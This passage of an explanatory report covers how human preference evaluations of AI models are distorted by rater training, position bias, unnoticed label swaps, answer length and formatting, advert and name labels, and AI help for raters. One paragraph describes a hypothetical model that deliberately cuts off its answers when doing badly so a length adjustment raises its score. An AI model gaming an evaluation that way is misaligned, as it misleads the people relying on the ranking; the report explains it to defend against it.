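Closer conformity did not always produce a better reward model. Training people in regret produced a better one, but the reward model learned from the partial-return group performed poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to choosing too few pairs that included a path reaching the destination early. Adding 50 such pairs with computer-generated labels improved the results.

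In a second follow-up, people learned a rule in the van game and then judged paths in a space game with different points. Those taught partial return matched that rule 86% of the time, up from 60%. Those taught regret matched theirs 73% of the time, the same as untrained people, and reported more trouble concentrating. Both groups' labels still produced better reward models than untrained people's labels did. A company that trains raters on simple cases should therefore check that they still apply the rule to real ones.

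Raters' opinions of a new design are of limited help in choosing one. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, asked six experienced in-house raters either to pick the best of five summaries or to rank as many of the top ones as they liked, using a new interface with a highlighting tool. Average agreement on the best summary fell from 0.59 to 0.46. It rose to 0.52 over the last 100 items, so unfamiliarity probably caused part of the drop. All six raters said the tool was useful, though one never used it. Gooding and colleagues suggest that raters may feel they have to praise an interface to keep their jobs.

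### Whether shaping raters is legitimate

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard shaping as an improvement. Every training method assumes a rule for how people turn their values into choices. If raters use a different rule, the reward model gets their values wrong, as in the coin example. Researchers can try to find a rule that fits people better, but they can also get people to follow the assumed rule more closely. On this view, raters still want the same things and only express them in a form the algorithm can interpret. The van game is evidence for this view because shaped labels usually led to better driving by a standard the raters did not set.

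One objection to teaching raters a rule is that the choice of rule often decides which option wins. The direct path wins under regret and the coin path wins under partial return. A company could likewise choose the rule that favours its own model, and outside a game there are no known points that would reveal a bad choice. The modest agreement among people taught partial return also suggests that labels can look consistent even when raters only partly accept the rule.

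Every wording has some influence on raters, so influence alone is no reason for evaluators to avoid shaping. People asked only which path they preferred still leaned towards one rule, though nobody had chosen that rule for them. Coyne's distinction between raters' roles implies that the objection is strongest when a company presents shaped labels as independent opinion. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting separate sets of labels under different rules, since each set contains information the other lacks. In a lottery, for example, labels based on partial return show that winning is better than losing, while labels based on regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

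Disclosure would settle some of this dispute. An evaluator can publish the exact question, the scale, the training materials, the number of raters removed and the treatment of ties, ideally with a record showing that these choices came before the results. Readers could then tell which rule the labels reflect and whether the evaluator changed it after seeing who won. Readers can see how fragile the wording result is only because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reported their exclusions and group sizes. Disclosure can't establish which rule is right or how the labels would have come out under a different question. Finding out the second requires putting that question to raters, which an outsider with the original materials could do on a small sample of the same pairs.

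## Ordering the answers and recording the choice

After choosing the question and scale, the designer must decide which of the two answers appears on the left and which comparison each rater sees first, then record what the rater clicked. Raters may favour an option because of where or when it appears, a tendency called position bias. The software may also record the wrong choice, and the rater may not notice.

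### Position on the screen

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only one extra term to allow for position. If r_L and r_R are the rewards of the left and right answers, and b is the raters' lean towards the left, then

P(left wins) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_L − r_R + b))).

If b is 0.2 and two answers are equally good, the left one wins 55% of the time. Leaderboards often report scores on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. One unit of reward equals about 174 Elo points, so a model that always appeared on the left would gain about 35 points without being any better.

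The lean can be much larger than that. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed programmers two AI completions of their code, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepted the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one. Over 1,600 users cast 11,604 votes, 86% of them for the top completion. The order was random, so better quality can't explain the lean, which corresponds to a b of about 1.8, or more than 300 Elo points.

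Chi and colleagues checked whether people were pressing Tab, which selected the top completion, by reflex. The median user took six seconds to choose the top completion and nine to choose the bottom one, so they concluded that the choice was not automatic. But six seconds is also long enough to read one completion, find it acceptable and carry on working. The timing data fit this explanation, because when the two completions were similar, people who chose the bottom one took longer but people who chose the top one did not, as would happen if only the first group were comparing them. Tab is also the usual key for accepting a suggestion, so the top completion worked much like a default.

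Position can also mean who speaks first. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates in which two AI debaters accused different suspects in a detective story. The debater accusing the real culprit spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two. The order never changed within a story, so the study can't separate any advantage of speaking first from the strength of the first speaker's case. In a related test, the researchers changed one side's arguments to exploit anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information received. Verdicts moved towards that side by about nine percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about −2 to 20, so there may be no effect.

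Raters paid to read both answers, as NVIDIA's were, may have almost no average lean toward either position. Good measurements of position bias in people are scarce, partly because they are hard to make. *FiRE* (2026), a study of machine translation, measured it only in AI judges, on the grounds that people may remember a pair when they see it again in reverse order. A designer therefore has to estimate b for the specific raters and screen being used.

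### What randomising the sides leaves behind

The usual remedy for a bias towards one side is to assign the sides at random. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), on which people play two AI-built browser games and vote for the better one, randomises the order and hides which system made each game until it has stored the vote. Each model then gets the favoured side in about half of its comparisons, so the bias gives no model an advantage in the long run.

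In a small review, chance can still put one model on the left more often than the other. If a reviewer makes 16 comparisons and flips a coin to assign the sides each time, there is about a one in five chance that one of the two models will be on the left at least 11 times. Putting each model on the left exactly eight times avoids this.

Even with perfect balance, a rater's preference for one side makes real differences in quality look smaller. If sides are random, a rater who always clicks the left answer gives every model about half the votes, however good or bad it is. A weaker preference shrinks the differences less. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated the size of this effect in *OSCAR*. Let D be the share of pairs of equally good answers on which the rater picks the left minus the share on which the rater picks the right. When two answers are close in quality, the measured gap between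 them is about (1 − D²) times the true gap.

| Lean (b) | Votes for the favoured side when answers are equal | Elo gain from always being there | Share of a small quality gap that remains after randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 35 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 87 | 94% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 174 | 79% |
| 1.8 (roughly Copilot Arena) | 86% | 313 | 49% |

*OSCAR* tested the formula on AI judges, one of which picked the first answer more than 99% of the time, but the algebra also applies to people. The loss is negligible for a lean of 0.2 and about half for Copilot Arena. Chi and colleagues randomised and logged the order, but fitted their scores without a position term. Their scores for ten models ran from 0.07 to −0.15, which implies that the best model would beat the worst about 55% of the time. If programmers' bias towards the top completion halved the gap, unbiased raters would prefer the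 best model nearer 61% of the time.

The loss also increases the number of votes an evaluation needs. By Lee's rule of thumb, detecting a true win rate of 55% takes about 1,050 votes. With a lean of 1.8 and sides assigned at random, the same difference appears as a win rate of 52.4%, which takes about 4,400 votes to detect. If positions were logged, the analyst can reduce this to roughly 2,200 by fitting b along with the rewards, which gives more weight to votes that went against the lean.

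Raters' individual leans can cause this loss even when they average zero. If half the raters lean left by 1.0 and half lean right by the same amount, about a fifth of any small quality gap still disappears. NVIDIA's balanced average therefore shows only that its raters had little shared lean. Checking for individual leans would require fitting a separate b for each rater.

### What raters saw before and alongside

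Most raters judge many items in a session, and earlier items can change how they judge later ones. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an annotator who, after several highly subjective texts in a row, tended to rate the next ones as less subjective than they otherwise would have. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a safety reviewer who has just read ten alarming transcripts might pass an eleventh that would have seemed worrying on its own.

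Showing each rater the answers in a different random order spreads order effects across the answers. It also lowers agreement between raters, because they judge the same answer after seeing different ones. A single fixed order could produce higher agreement but a worse result, because every rater would make the same error on the same answer. It would also let whoever sets the order put the weakest answers just before one they want to look good.

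The output shown alongside an answer can matter more. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021), crowd workers scored short stories by GPT-2, an early language model, from 1 to 5. Some workers saw only the GPT-2 story, and others saw it next to a human-written story on the same prompt. Three English teachers also scored the GPT-2 stories, a week after scoring 200 human-written ones.

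| Who scored the GPT-2 stories | Coherence | Relevance to the prompt | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, GPT-2 story alone | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Crowd workers, next to a human story | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers, a week after human stories | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

On some days, workers who saw only one kind of story scored GPT-2 about as highly as human writers. When workers saw the two kinds side by side, they scored GPT-2 well below the human writers on everything except grammar. Karpinska and colleagues used different workers for each version, and that could explain part of the change. When the researchers repeated the human-story task on three days, the average score varied by up to 0.25 for relevance and up to 0.36 for likability. GPT-2's fall of 0.74 in relevance is far too large to be explained by a change of workers, but this is less certain for its fall of 0.43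 in likability.

The teachers' scores suggest that the side-by-side version was closer to the truth, at least for relevance and likability. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most crowd workers rated only one or two. Raters without a standard will probably take one from whatever is on the screen. A human reference text sets a high standard. If a developer instead chose an old, weak model for comparison, the standard would be low and its new model would look better, even if every statement was true and every vote was fair.

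Direct comparisons have this problem too. The Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model a single score that holds against every opponent, but *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) found that votes on Chatbot Arena do not fit this rule. People tell similar options apart more sharply, so a small improvement may win more votes against an earlier version of the same model than against an equally strong model with a different style. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) reports that the site's operators chose the pairings and showed closely matched models together more often, because those comparisons are the most uncertain. They weighted the votes to correct for the uneven pairing. But if one score per model is not enough, a model's rank still depends partly on which other models are on the list.

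### Whether raters notice a wrong record

A label is only useful if it matches what the rater chose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters would notice a mismatch, using choice blindness, an established method from psychology. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of short AI answers. After some choices, they saw a new page with one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page showed the answer the person had rejected.

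Raters did not point out the error in 182 of the 200 swapped trials (91%), and 39 of the 50 raters missed it in all four of theirs. One rater had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

Some raters remembered their original choice even in trials where the swap went undetected. In 69 of the 200 trials, the rater's written reason described the answer they had originally picked, although a different one was on the screen. In 42 trials, the reason described the swapped answer, so the rater was justifying a choice they had never made. In 71, the reason was too generic to tell. None of these raters reported an error, so the wrong label would have stayed in the data.

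The setting made the swaps hard to spot. The page showed only one answer, without its A or B label, whereas real labelling tools often keep both answers on screen. The answers were at most 500 characters long and came from an older public dataset. Participants agreed with that dataset's labels only 56% of the time, and many probably had only a weak preference. An expert who has spent an hour on one transcript may be much more likely to notice a swap. Wu's 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94% is somewhat too narrow, because it treats four trials from the same person as independent.

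The experiment shows that raters are unlikely to catch a fault or a manipulation, but it provides no evidence that existing labels are swapped, because Wu made the swaps. Wu does cite a real fault, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI-generated preference ratings. People found the bug by manual inspection months after the dataset's release, and correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

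A detection rate of 9% per swap could still expose a large fault, provided that complaints reach someone who counts them and has no reason to ignore them. If a bug reversed 1,000 labels and raters objected to 9% of them, there would be about 90 complaints.

### What swapped labels do to a reward model

Wu then measured the damage wrong labels do by training reward models of two sizes on about 160,000 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, with a random share of the labels swapped. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's reward margin, which is the average reward of the preferred answers in a test set minus that of the rejected ones. Halving the larger model's margin took 33%. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer got the higher reward, hardly changed at low rates, falling only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped.

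Randomly swapping labels can shrink the measured reward gap without changing accuracy. Suppose 95% of raters would choose answer A over answer B, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.94. If a fault swaps 16% of the labels at random, the share recorded for A falls to 0.95 × 0.84 + 0.05 × 0.16, or about 81%. The reward gap that fits this share is 1.42, less than half the original. Accuracy on this pair does not change, because A is still ahead. Random swaps pull every share towards 50% without crossing it, as long as they affect fewer than half the labels.

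The reward model still ranks most answers in the same order, so a halved margin is less serious than it sounds. But accuracy understates how much the rankings change. At a swap rate of 10%, the reward model ranked about 11% of test pairs differently, though some of those changes may be ordinary variation between training runs. Nearly as many rankings changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. A developer that monitors only accuracy would probably not investigate such a small drop.

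The damage depends heavily on which labels are wrong. Wu also swapped 30% of the labels by choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Swapping the large-margin pairs left the signal largely intact, but swapping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed it. After the small-margin swap, the smaller model changed its verdict on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were swapped at random and so carried no information.

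One reason is that once a reward model has learned the obvious differences, it learns mostly from close pairs, so swapped labels on those pairs teach it the finer distinctions backwards. Each label changes the rewards in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability that the model already gives to the recorded choice. A correctly labelled pair at 95% therefore has a weight of only 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a pair at 50%. But a swapped label on a clear pair has a weight of 0.95 in the wrong direction, so this explanation is incomplete. Such errors probably do less harm because the feature that makes a pair clear, such as a dangerous instruction in one answer, also appears in many correctly labelled pairs.

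Raters are also least reliable on close pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer 74% of the time if they had first called it much better, but only 59% if they had called it slightly better. Position bias also changes the most votes when answers are nearly equal. The researchers therefore tested their reward model only on the clear preferences. That gives a cleaner test, but it can't show whether the model gets the close cases right.

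### A procedure for order and records

An evaluator can guard against most of these problems cheaply, by building the precautions into the software before the first rater starts.

1. **Assign sides and sequence on a server.** The server should draw them at random for each rater, give every model each side equally often, and save the plan. Wu kept the list of swapped trials on the server so that it never reached the participants' browsers. The same precaution stops raters from working out which side a model is on.
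2. **Log what surrounded each vote.** The record should include the side, the other answer shown and the item's place in the session. An analyst can then fit b, overall and for each rater, and outsiders can repeat the calculation.
3. **Repeat some pairs with the sides reversed.** A gap of several days and some unrelated items in between make it harder to remember the first judgment.
4. **Store the first choice before showing anything else.** Any correction should be a new entry that leaves the old one in place. A confirmation page should show both answers with the chosen one marked.

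Reversed pairs make it possible to estimate b without knowing which answers are better. The estimate compares the number of pairs on which a rater chose the left answer both times with the number on which the rater chose the right answer both times. Under the formula with the position term, the ratio of the first count to the second is exp(2b) on average, because the difference in quality cancels out. If raters chose the left twice on 30 pairs and the right twice on 20, b is half the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about 0.2. Raters who remember which answer they chose and pick it again will reduce both counts, which makes the estimate less precise but shouldn't bias it much.

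The record of first choices is convincing only if the party with a stake in the result can't edit it unnoticed. A simple method is to compute a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, for each day's file and send it to an outside auditor the same day. The hash can't reveal whether the software stored the right click. To check that, the evaluator can ask raters for written reasons on a sample of votes and compare them with the recorded answers. In Wu's experiment, such a comparison could have flagged the 69 swaps that raters described from memory as well as the 18 that they reported.

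## Separating length, formatting and labels from substance

Length, headings and tone can affect votes even when answers are assigned to sides at random, because they are part of the answer. An evaluator who wants to compare content can estimate the effect of these features from the votes and subtract it, or make the answers look alike before anyone votes. Labels, such as a model's name or a note that a passage is an advertisement, are usually easier to deal with because the evaluator can often leave them out.

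### How a blind arena works

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, hides the names of the two models until the user has voted for one answer, for a tie or for "both bad". Since a redesign in May 2025, users can continue the conversation after voting. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that the site then picks two new models and gives both of them the winning answer as context. Gemini models did better in these conversations when the earlier answers also came from Gemini models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in comparisons that begin partway through an ordinary chat, models also won more often when the earlier answers came from the same company's models. Arena added a correction for this advantage in May 2026.

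Users can also undo the blinding by asking a model who made it. Arena uses a language model to find such conversations and discards the votes from them, which made up less than 4% of the total in July 2025.

SEAL Showdown is a rival leaderboard run by Scale AI, one of the firms that labelled NVIDIA's data. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an app in which people chat with a model of their choice. The app occasionally invites them to compare the model's next answer with another model's, and it hides both models' names until they vote. They can decline only before seeing either answer, so nobody can skip a comparison because of how the answers look.

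Users can still see an answer's style when the models' names are hidden. On SEAL Showdown, an answer 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also preferred richer formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take the wait as a sign of deeper thought, but acknowledges that something else could explain the correlation.

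Tone matters too. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a 2025 analysis of Arena votes by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

These raw win rates don't show how a model's win rate would change if it simply wrote more or sounded more cheerful. Models that write long answers may also be better models, and a long answer may contain something the user needed. A regression is needed to separate the effect of model quality from users' preference for length.

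### Style control

Style control is a statistical adjustment that estimates how outputs would rank if length and formatting were equal. Arena's operators introduced it in 2024 by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, much like the extra term for position. With length as the only style feature, the formula becomes

P(A wins) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + g·z))),

where z is the difference in length between the two answers and g is the effect of that difference on the vote. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the post in which the operators derived the method, measures the difference relative to the total:

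(length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B).

LMSYS measures the difference in length between two answers by dividing the difference in tokens by the total. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then rescales the result to get z, so that a z of 1 is one standard deviation. Headings, bold passages and lists each get their own z and weight g, and LMSYS adds the terms together.

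The regression estimates g and all the rewards together. It can separate them because each model's answers vary in length across prompts. If A beats B more often when A's answer is the longer one, g will be positive. The rewards then describe the models at z = 0, where their answers have equal relative length.

Suppose g is 0.25 and two answers are equally good, but one is longer by one standard deviation. The longer answer wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.25)), or 56%, which is equivalent to a lead of about 43 Elo points. On SEAL Showdown in September 2025, only 47 points separated the third-highest score from the tenth, so an advantage of this size can move a model several places.

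The same arithmetic can remove the effect of length from an observed win rate. If A beats B 60% of the time and A's answers are consistently longer by one standard deviation, the gap is 0.41 in log-odds. Subtracting 0.25 for length leaves 0.16, which gives A an adjusted win rate of about 54%.

In LMSYS's 2024 regression, the coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. An answer one standard deviation ahead on all three kinds of formatting, but no longer than its rival, would win only 52% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficients rose to 0.111 for lists, 0.044 for headings and 0.056 for bold text, probably because heavily formatted answers also tend to be long. The estimated effect of a feature therefore depends on which other features the analyst includes.

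The adjustment changed the ranking considerably. Models can share a rank in this table because LMSYS doesn't separate models whose scores are too close to distinguish.

| Model (2024) | Unadjusted rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
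| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS called the effects of formatting second-order, but adjusting for formatting helped Claude 3 Opus far more than adjusting for length did. An effect that is small on average can still matter a lot for a model that formats its answers unusually.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea earlier to AI judges, estimating what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as those of the model it was compared with. Before the adjustment, one version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 22.9% against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Adjusting for length narrowed the range to 41.9%–51.6%. People may react less strongly to length than that AI judge did, but the experiment shows how much one line of instructions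 can change a score when nobody adjusts for length.

### Citations

An answer that cites sources looks more trustworthy, whether or not the sources support it. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this using about 12,000 votes from a branch of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. The coefficient for the number of cited sources was 0.209, so an answer with one standard deviation more citations than an otherwise equal one would win about 55% of the time.

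They then used a language model to check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited page supported its claim. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Users apparently gave nearly as much credit for an irrelevant citation as for a supporting one, which would reward a model for adding irrelevant links. The analysis is correlational, though, and a model that cites many pages may have read more and written a better answer.

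Expert readers may judge citations differently. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by researchers who had asked about the scientific literature. Increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in citation diversity raised it by 1.8 points. In a much smaller dataset with 31 PhD-level raters, answers lost about 10 points for each standard deviation of mismatch between the citations in the text and the reference list. These results may differ from Search Arena's partly because Miroyan and colleagues counted cited sources, while Hou and colleagues separated repeated citations from varied ones. Raters who know the field are also more likely to notice padding.

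### Current practice

Arena has both extended and limited the method. Chen and colleagues added emojis and tone to the regression in April 2025. Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. No tone coefficient exceeded 0.043 in absolute value, and emojis had almost no independent effect. In August 2025 Arena made the plain Bradley-Terry model the default for its search leaderboard, because style affected votes differently there and the operators wanted to study how. Arena still maintained a style-controlled text ranking in 2026, when the user andreferretti noted in *Text style control is out of sync* that a recent Gemini model was missing from the published data.

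Scale AI's SEAL Showdown adjusts for the number of tokens and formatting elements in an answer and for its loading time. Together, these adjustments moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes long answers, from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first. Formatting mattered most for OpenAI's o3, and adjusting for formatting alone would have moved it from ninth place to fifth. Scale AI had shown o3's answers as the developer interface returned them, often without formatting, so o3 had been losing votes partly because of how it was connected to the app.

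### The Llama 4 case

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, and a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental ranked second on the arena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. This version differed from the one people could download. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users noticed the released version lacked the arena version's expressive, emoji-filled answers.

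Meta had disclosed the difference, though not prominently. TechEdt (2025) notes that the announcement called the arena entry an "experimental chat version" and that Meta's website described it as optimised for conversation. Neowin reported that a Meta executive denied the company had manipulated its benchmark scores, but the unmodified model then ranked below rivals that were months old.

In a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced, the operator said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the public version to the leaderboard and promised new rules. Chen and colleagues found that the experimental model fell in the ranking when they adjusted for style and tone, so part of its success came from features that the regression could measure. Each vote may have been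 a sincere preference between the two answers on the screen, but it was misleading to attach the result to a model that wrote differently.

Arena's rules as of April 2026 address that problem. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a developer who wants a published score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the tested model until it can test the public version. Arena marks a score based on pre-release votes as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

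Developers keep some influence under these rules. They can still test several variants privately, which Singh and colleagues criticised. They may also choose the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. Dubois and colleagues' experiment suggests that a sentence in those instructions could change the length of every answer. An operator could reduce this problem by publishing the system prompt or using the one that ordinary customers get.

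### Advertising labels

A label changes what raters know about an answer without changing its content. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how an advertising label affects where people prefer an advert to appear. In 258 conversations, they inserted the same advert at four places in each answer. Raters compared the placements in pairs, once with the advert marked "Sponsored" and once with it unmarked. Ai and colleagues fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties and order, and scaled the four placements' scores to add up to 1.

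| Place of the advert | Overall preference, no label | Overall preference, with label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Early in the answer | 0.235 | 0.208 |
| Late in the answer | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| After the answer | 0.281 | 0.364 |

People preferred the advert late in the answer when it had no label, but after the answer when it had one. Excluding ties, placing it late in the answer would beat placing it after the answer 56% of the time without a label and 41% with one. The preference probably changed because an unlabelled advert can pass as part of the answer, whereas a labelled one interrupts it.

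The experiment shows that an evaluator has to test the version users will see. A company that ran its study without labels and then added them at launch would choose the wrong placement, and could still cite thousands of human judgments in support. The experiment doesn't show whether labelling an advert makes people like the answer less, because no rater compared a labelled version with an unlabelled one.

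### The name of the model or its maker

The best evidence on how names affect judgments comes from experiments that label a text as human or AI. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), people choosing between rephrased texts preferred the AI's version 51.2% of the time without labels and 68.4% of the time when that version was labelled "Human Generated". The effect was smaller in *The human-authorship halo* (2025), where labels shifted choices between literary passages by 13.7 percentage points towards the one marked as human.

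When people rate human-labelled text above AI-labelled text, the human label may be raising ratings rather than the AI label lowering them. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge fallacious arguments, the average overall rating was 3.90 with a human label, 3.14 with an AI label and 3.02 with no label. The last two did not differ significantly, so the gap seems to come mainly from the human label. That analysis included only the 415 participants who correctly recalled their label, and they may have paid more attention to it than others would.

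None of these three experiments had people judge the same answer under the names of rival AI companies, which is the test evaluators would find most useful. The available studies with company names used AI judges, and their results conflict. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that false names could shift preferences by as much as 50 percentage points. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges favoured their own answers to 200 medical questions, and revealing the names reduced that bias by only about 8%. The judges presumably reacted to familiar style or reasoning, which remained visible when the names were hidden.

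Reviewers may still recognise a model by its style when its name is hidden. A safety reviewer who uses the company's model every day, for example, could probably pick out its answers from their layout and recurring phrases. The evaluator can check for this by asking reviewers, after they have finished, to guess which model wrote each answer. If they guess much better than chance, hiding the names was not enough to blind them. Hiding names still takes almost no effort, and the effects of human and AI labels are large enough to justify it.

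### When style is part of the quality

Style control has a serious weakness, which LMSYS acknowledged from the start. Length and quality can have the same cause. A model that explains its reasoning step by step may write a longer and better answer. The regression will then attribute some of the improvement to length, and the adjusted ranking will place the model lower than it should.

Search Arena's results suggest that this happens. The length coefficient was 0.334 across all prompts but only 0.156 when users wanted to look up a fact. If people simply liked long text, the two figures would probably be closer. Length may matter more on open-ended questions because the extra text often contains something people want, although padding may also be harder to recognise there. Loading time raises the same difficulty on SEAL Showdown. Some models spend extra time reasoning before they answer, and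 Scale AI found that this helped on difficult prompts. Adjusting for the delay may also remove some of the benefit of the reasoning.

A developer could exploit the length adjustment. Dubois and colleagues describe a model that deliberately cuts off its answers whenever it is doing badly. Its worst answers would then also be its shortest, so a simple regression would attribute the losses to length and raise the model's own score. To guard against this, they shrink the length coefficient slightly towards zero, so that the regression attributes as much of the losses as possible to the model's own score.

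Conversely, answers matched on length and formatting can still differ in style that nobody measured. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.17 million answers on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Highly voted answers stood out more for emotional appeal and memorable expression than for explicit reasoning. Votes on those sites measure popularity more than quality, but a chatbot could presumably win arena votes in the same way, and counting tokens and headings would not reveal it.

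Whether to adjust a ranking for style depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone choosing a chatbot for everyday use will get its style along with its content, so the unadjusted ranking is relevant, provided the tested version is the one available to users. Someone who wants to know which model is more accurate has good reason to adjust, but would learn more from having experts check the models' claims.

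### Making the answers look alike beforehand

The alternative is to remove differences in style before the vote. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *SciArena* for questions about scientific literature. They gave both models the same retrieved passages and told them to write plain text, without bullet points or bold type. A language model from OpenAI then made the formatting consistent. Hou and colleagues, who took most of the comparisons they analysed from SciArena, found that length had no significant effect on those votes. The plain format may be one reason, but the voters' expertise may be another.

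Normalising an answer can change its meaning, and the tool SciArena used for this came from a company whose models were in the competition. An evaluator should compare a sample of answers before and after the clean-up, ideally using people who don't know which model wrote them. Length is also hard to equalise, because cutting a long answer removes content, and telling every model to write 200 words tests how well it can summarise. Miroyan and colleagues turned off citations when they entered a search model in the general arena, so that the links would not attract votes. That made the comparison fairer in one respect but removed something that users of a search model need.

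| Situation | Better approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The difference comes from the software that delivers the answers, as with o3's missing formatting | Normalise beforehand | The feature isn't part of what the model offers its users |
| A safety review or audit has only a few dozen judgments | Normalise beforehand | There is too little data to estimate a style effect |
| A leaderboard has many thousands of votes on products as people use them | Adjust afterwards and publish both rankings | Readers can see the preference for the whole product and the part linked to style |
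| The feature carries content, as length and citations do | Adjust afterwards, and check the content separately | Removing the feature would change what people are judging |

Neither approach measures how much a feature affects people's votes. That takes an experiment in which the evaluator shows the same answer with formatting to some raters and without it to others, as Ai and colleagues did with the advertising label. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Formatting is easier to test than length because software can remove heading styles and bold type without changing the words.

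Until such trials are common, whoever runs the regression has considerable influence over the ranking. LMSYS admits that what counts as a confounder (a feature that distorts the comparison) is partly a matter of interpretation. Grok-2 mini ranked sixth or eighteenth in 2024 depending on that interpretation. Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can test another definition of style on the published data. Scale AI keeps its votes private to stop developers from training on them. This is reasonable, but outsiders then have to accept Scale AI's choice of features or persuade it to run the alternatives.

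## Giving raters help from an AI

Raters who can't tell whether an answer is correct may judge it by its length or citations instead. An evaluator can give them help from another AI, such as a critique of the answer, evidence from the web or a suggested label. The evaluator may also hope to save money, since checking a suggestion sounds quicker than starting from nothing. But the help is sometimes wrong, and even correct help directs the raters' attention. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports from a feasibility study that a detailed AI critique can cover a lot of evidence and also influence which issues the human supervisors look at.

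### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following an AI aid when it is wrong, so that the person does worse than without it. Under-reliance means rejecting the aid when it is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI advice, suggests how common each can be. These are the approximate results per 100 decisions:

| | AI advice right | AI advice wrong |
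|---|---|---|
| Person followed it | 54 | 15 |
| Person overrode it | 21 | 10 |

The study reports the two figures for overriding, and the other two follow from its average rate of appropriate decisions, about 64%. People who overrode the AI were twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. They would have done better if they had always followed the AI's advice, which was right about 75% of the time.

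The 21 decisions in the bottom left are under-reliance. The 15 in the top right are only possible cases of over-reliance, because some of these people would have made the same mistake on their own. To tell the difference, an evaluator can compare aided people with a group that works without help, or ask each person for an answer before showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes how to count over-reliance with the second method. A decision counts if the person's first answer was right, the advice was wrong and the person switched. It doesn't count if the first answer agreed with the advice, because nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect.

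### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

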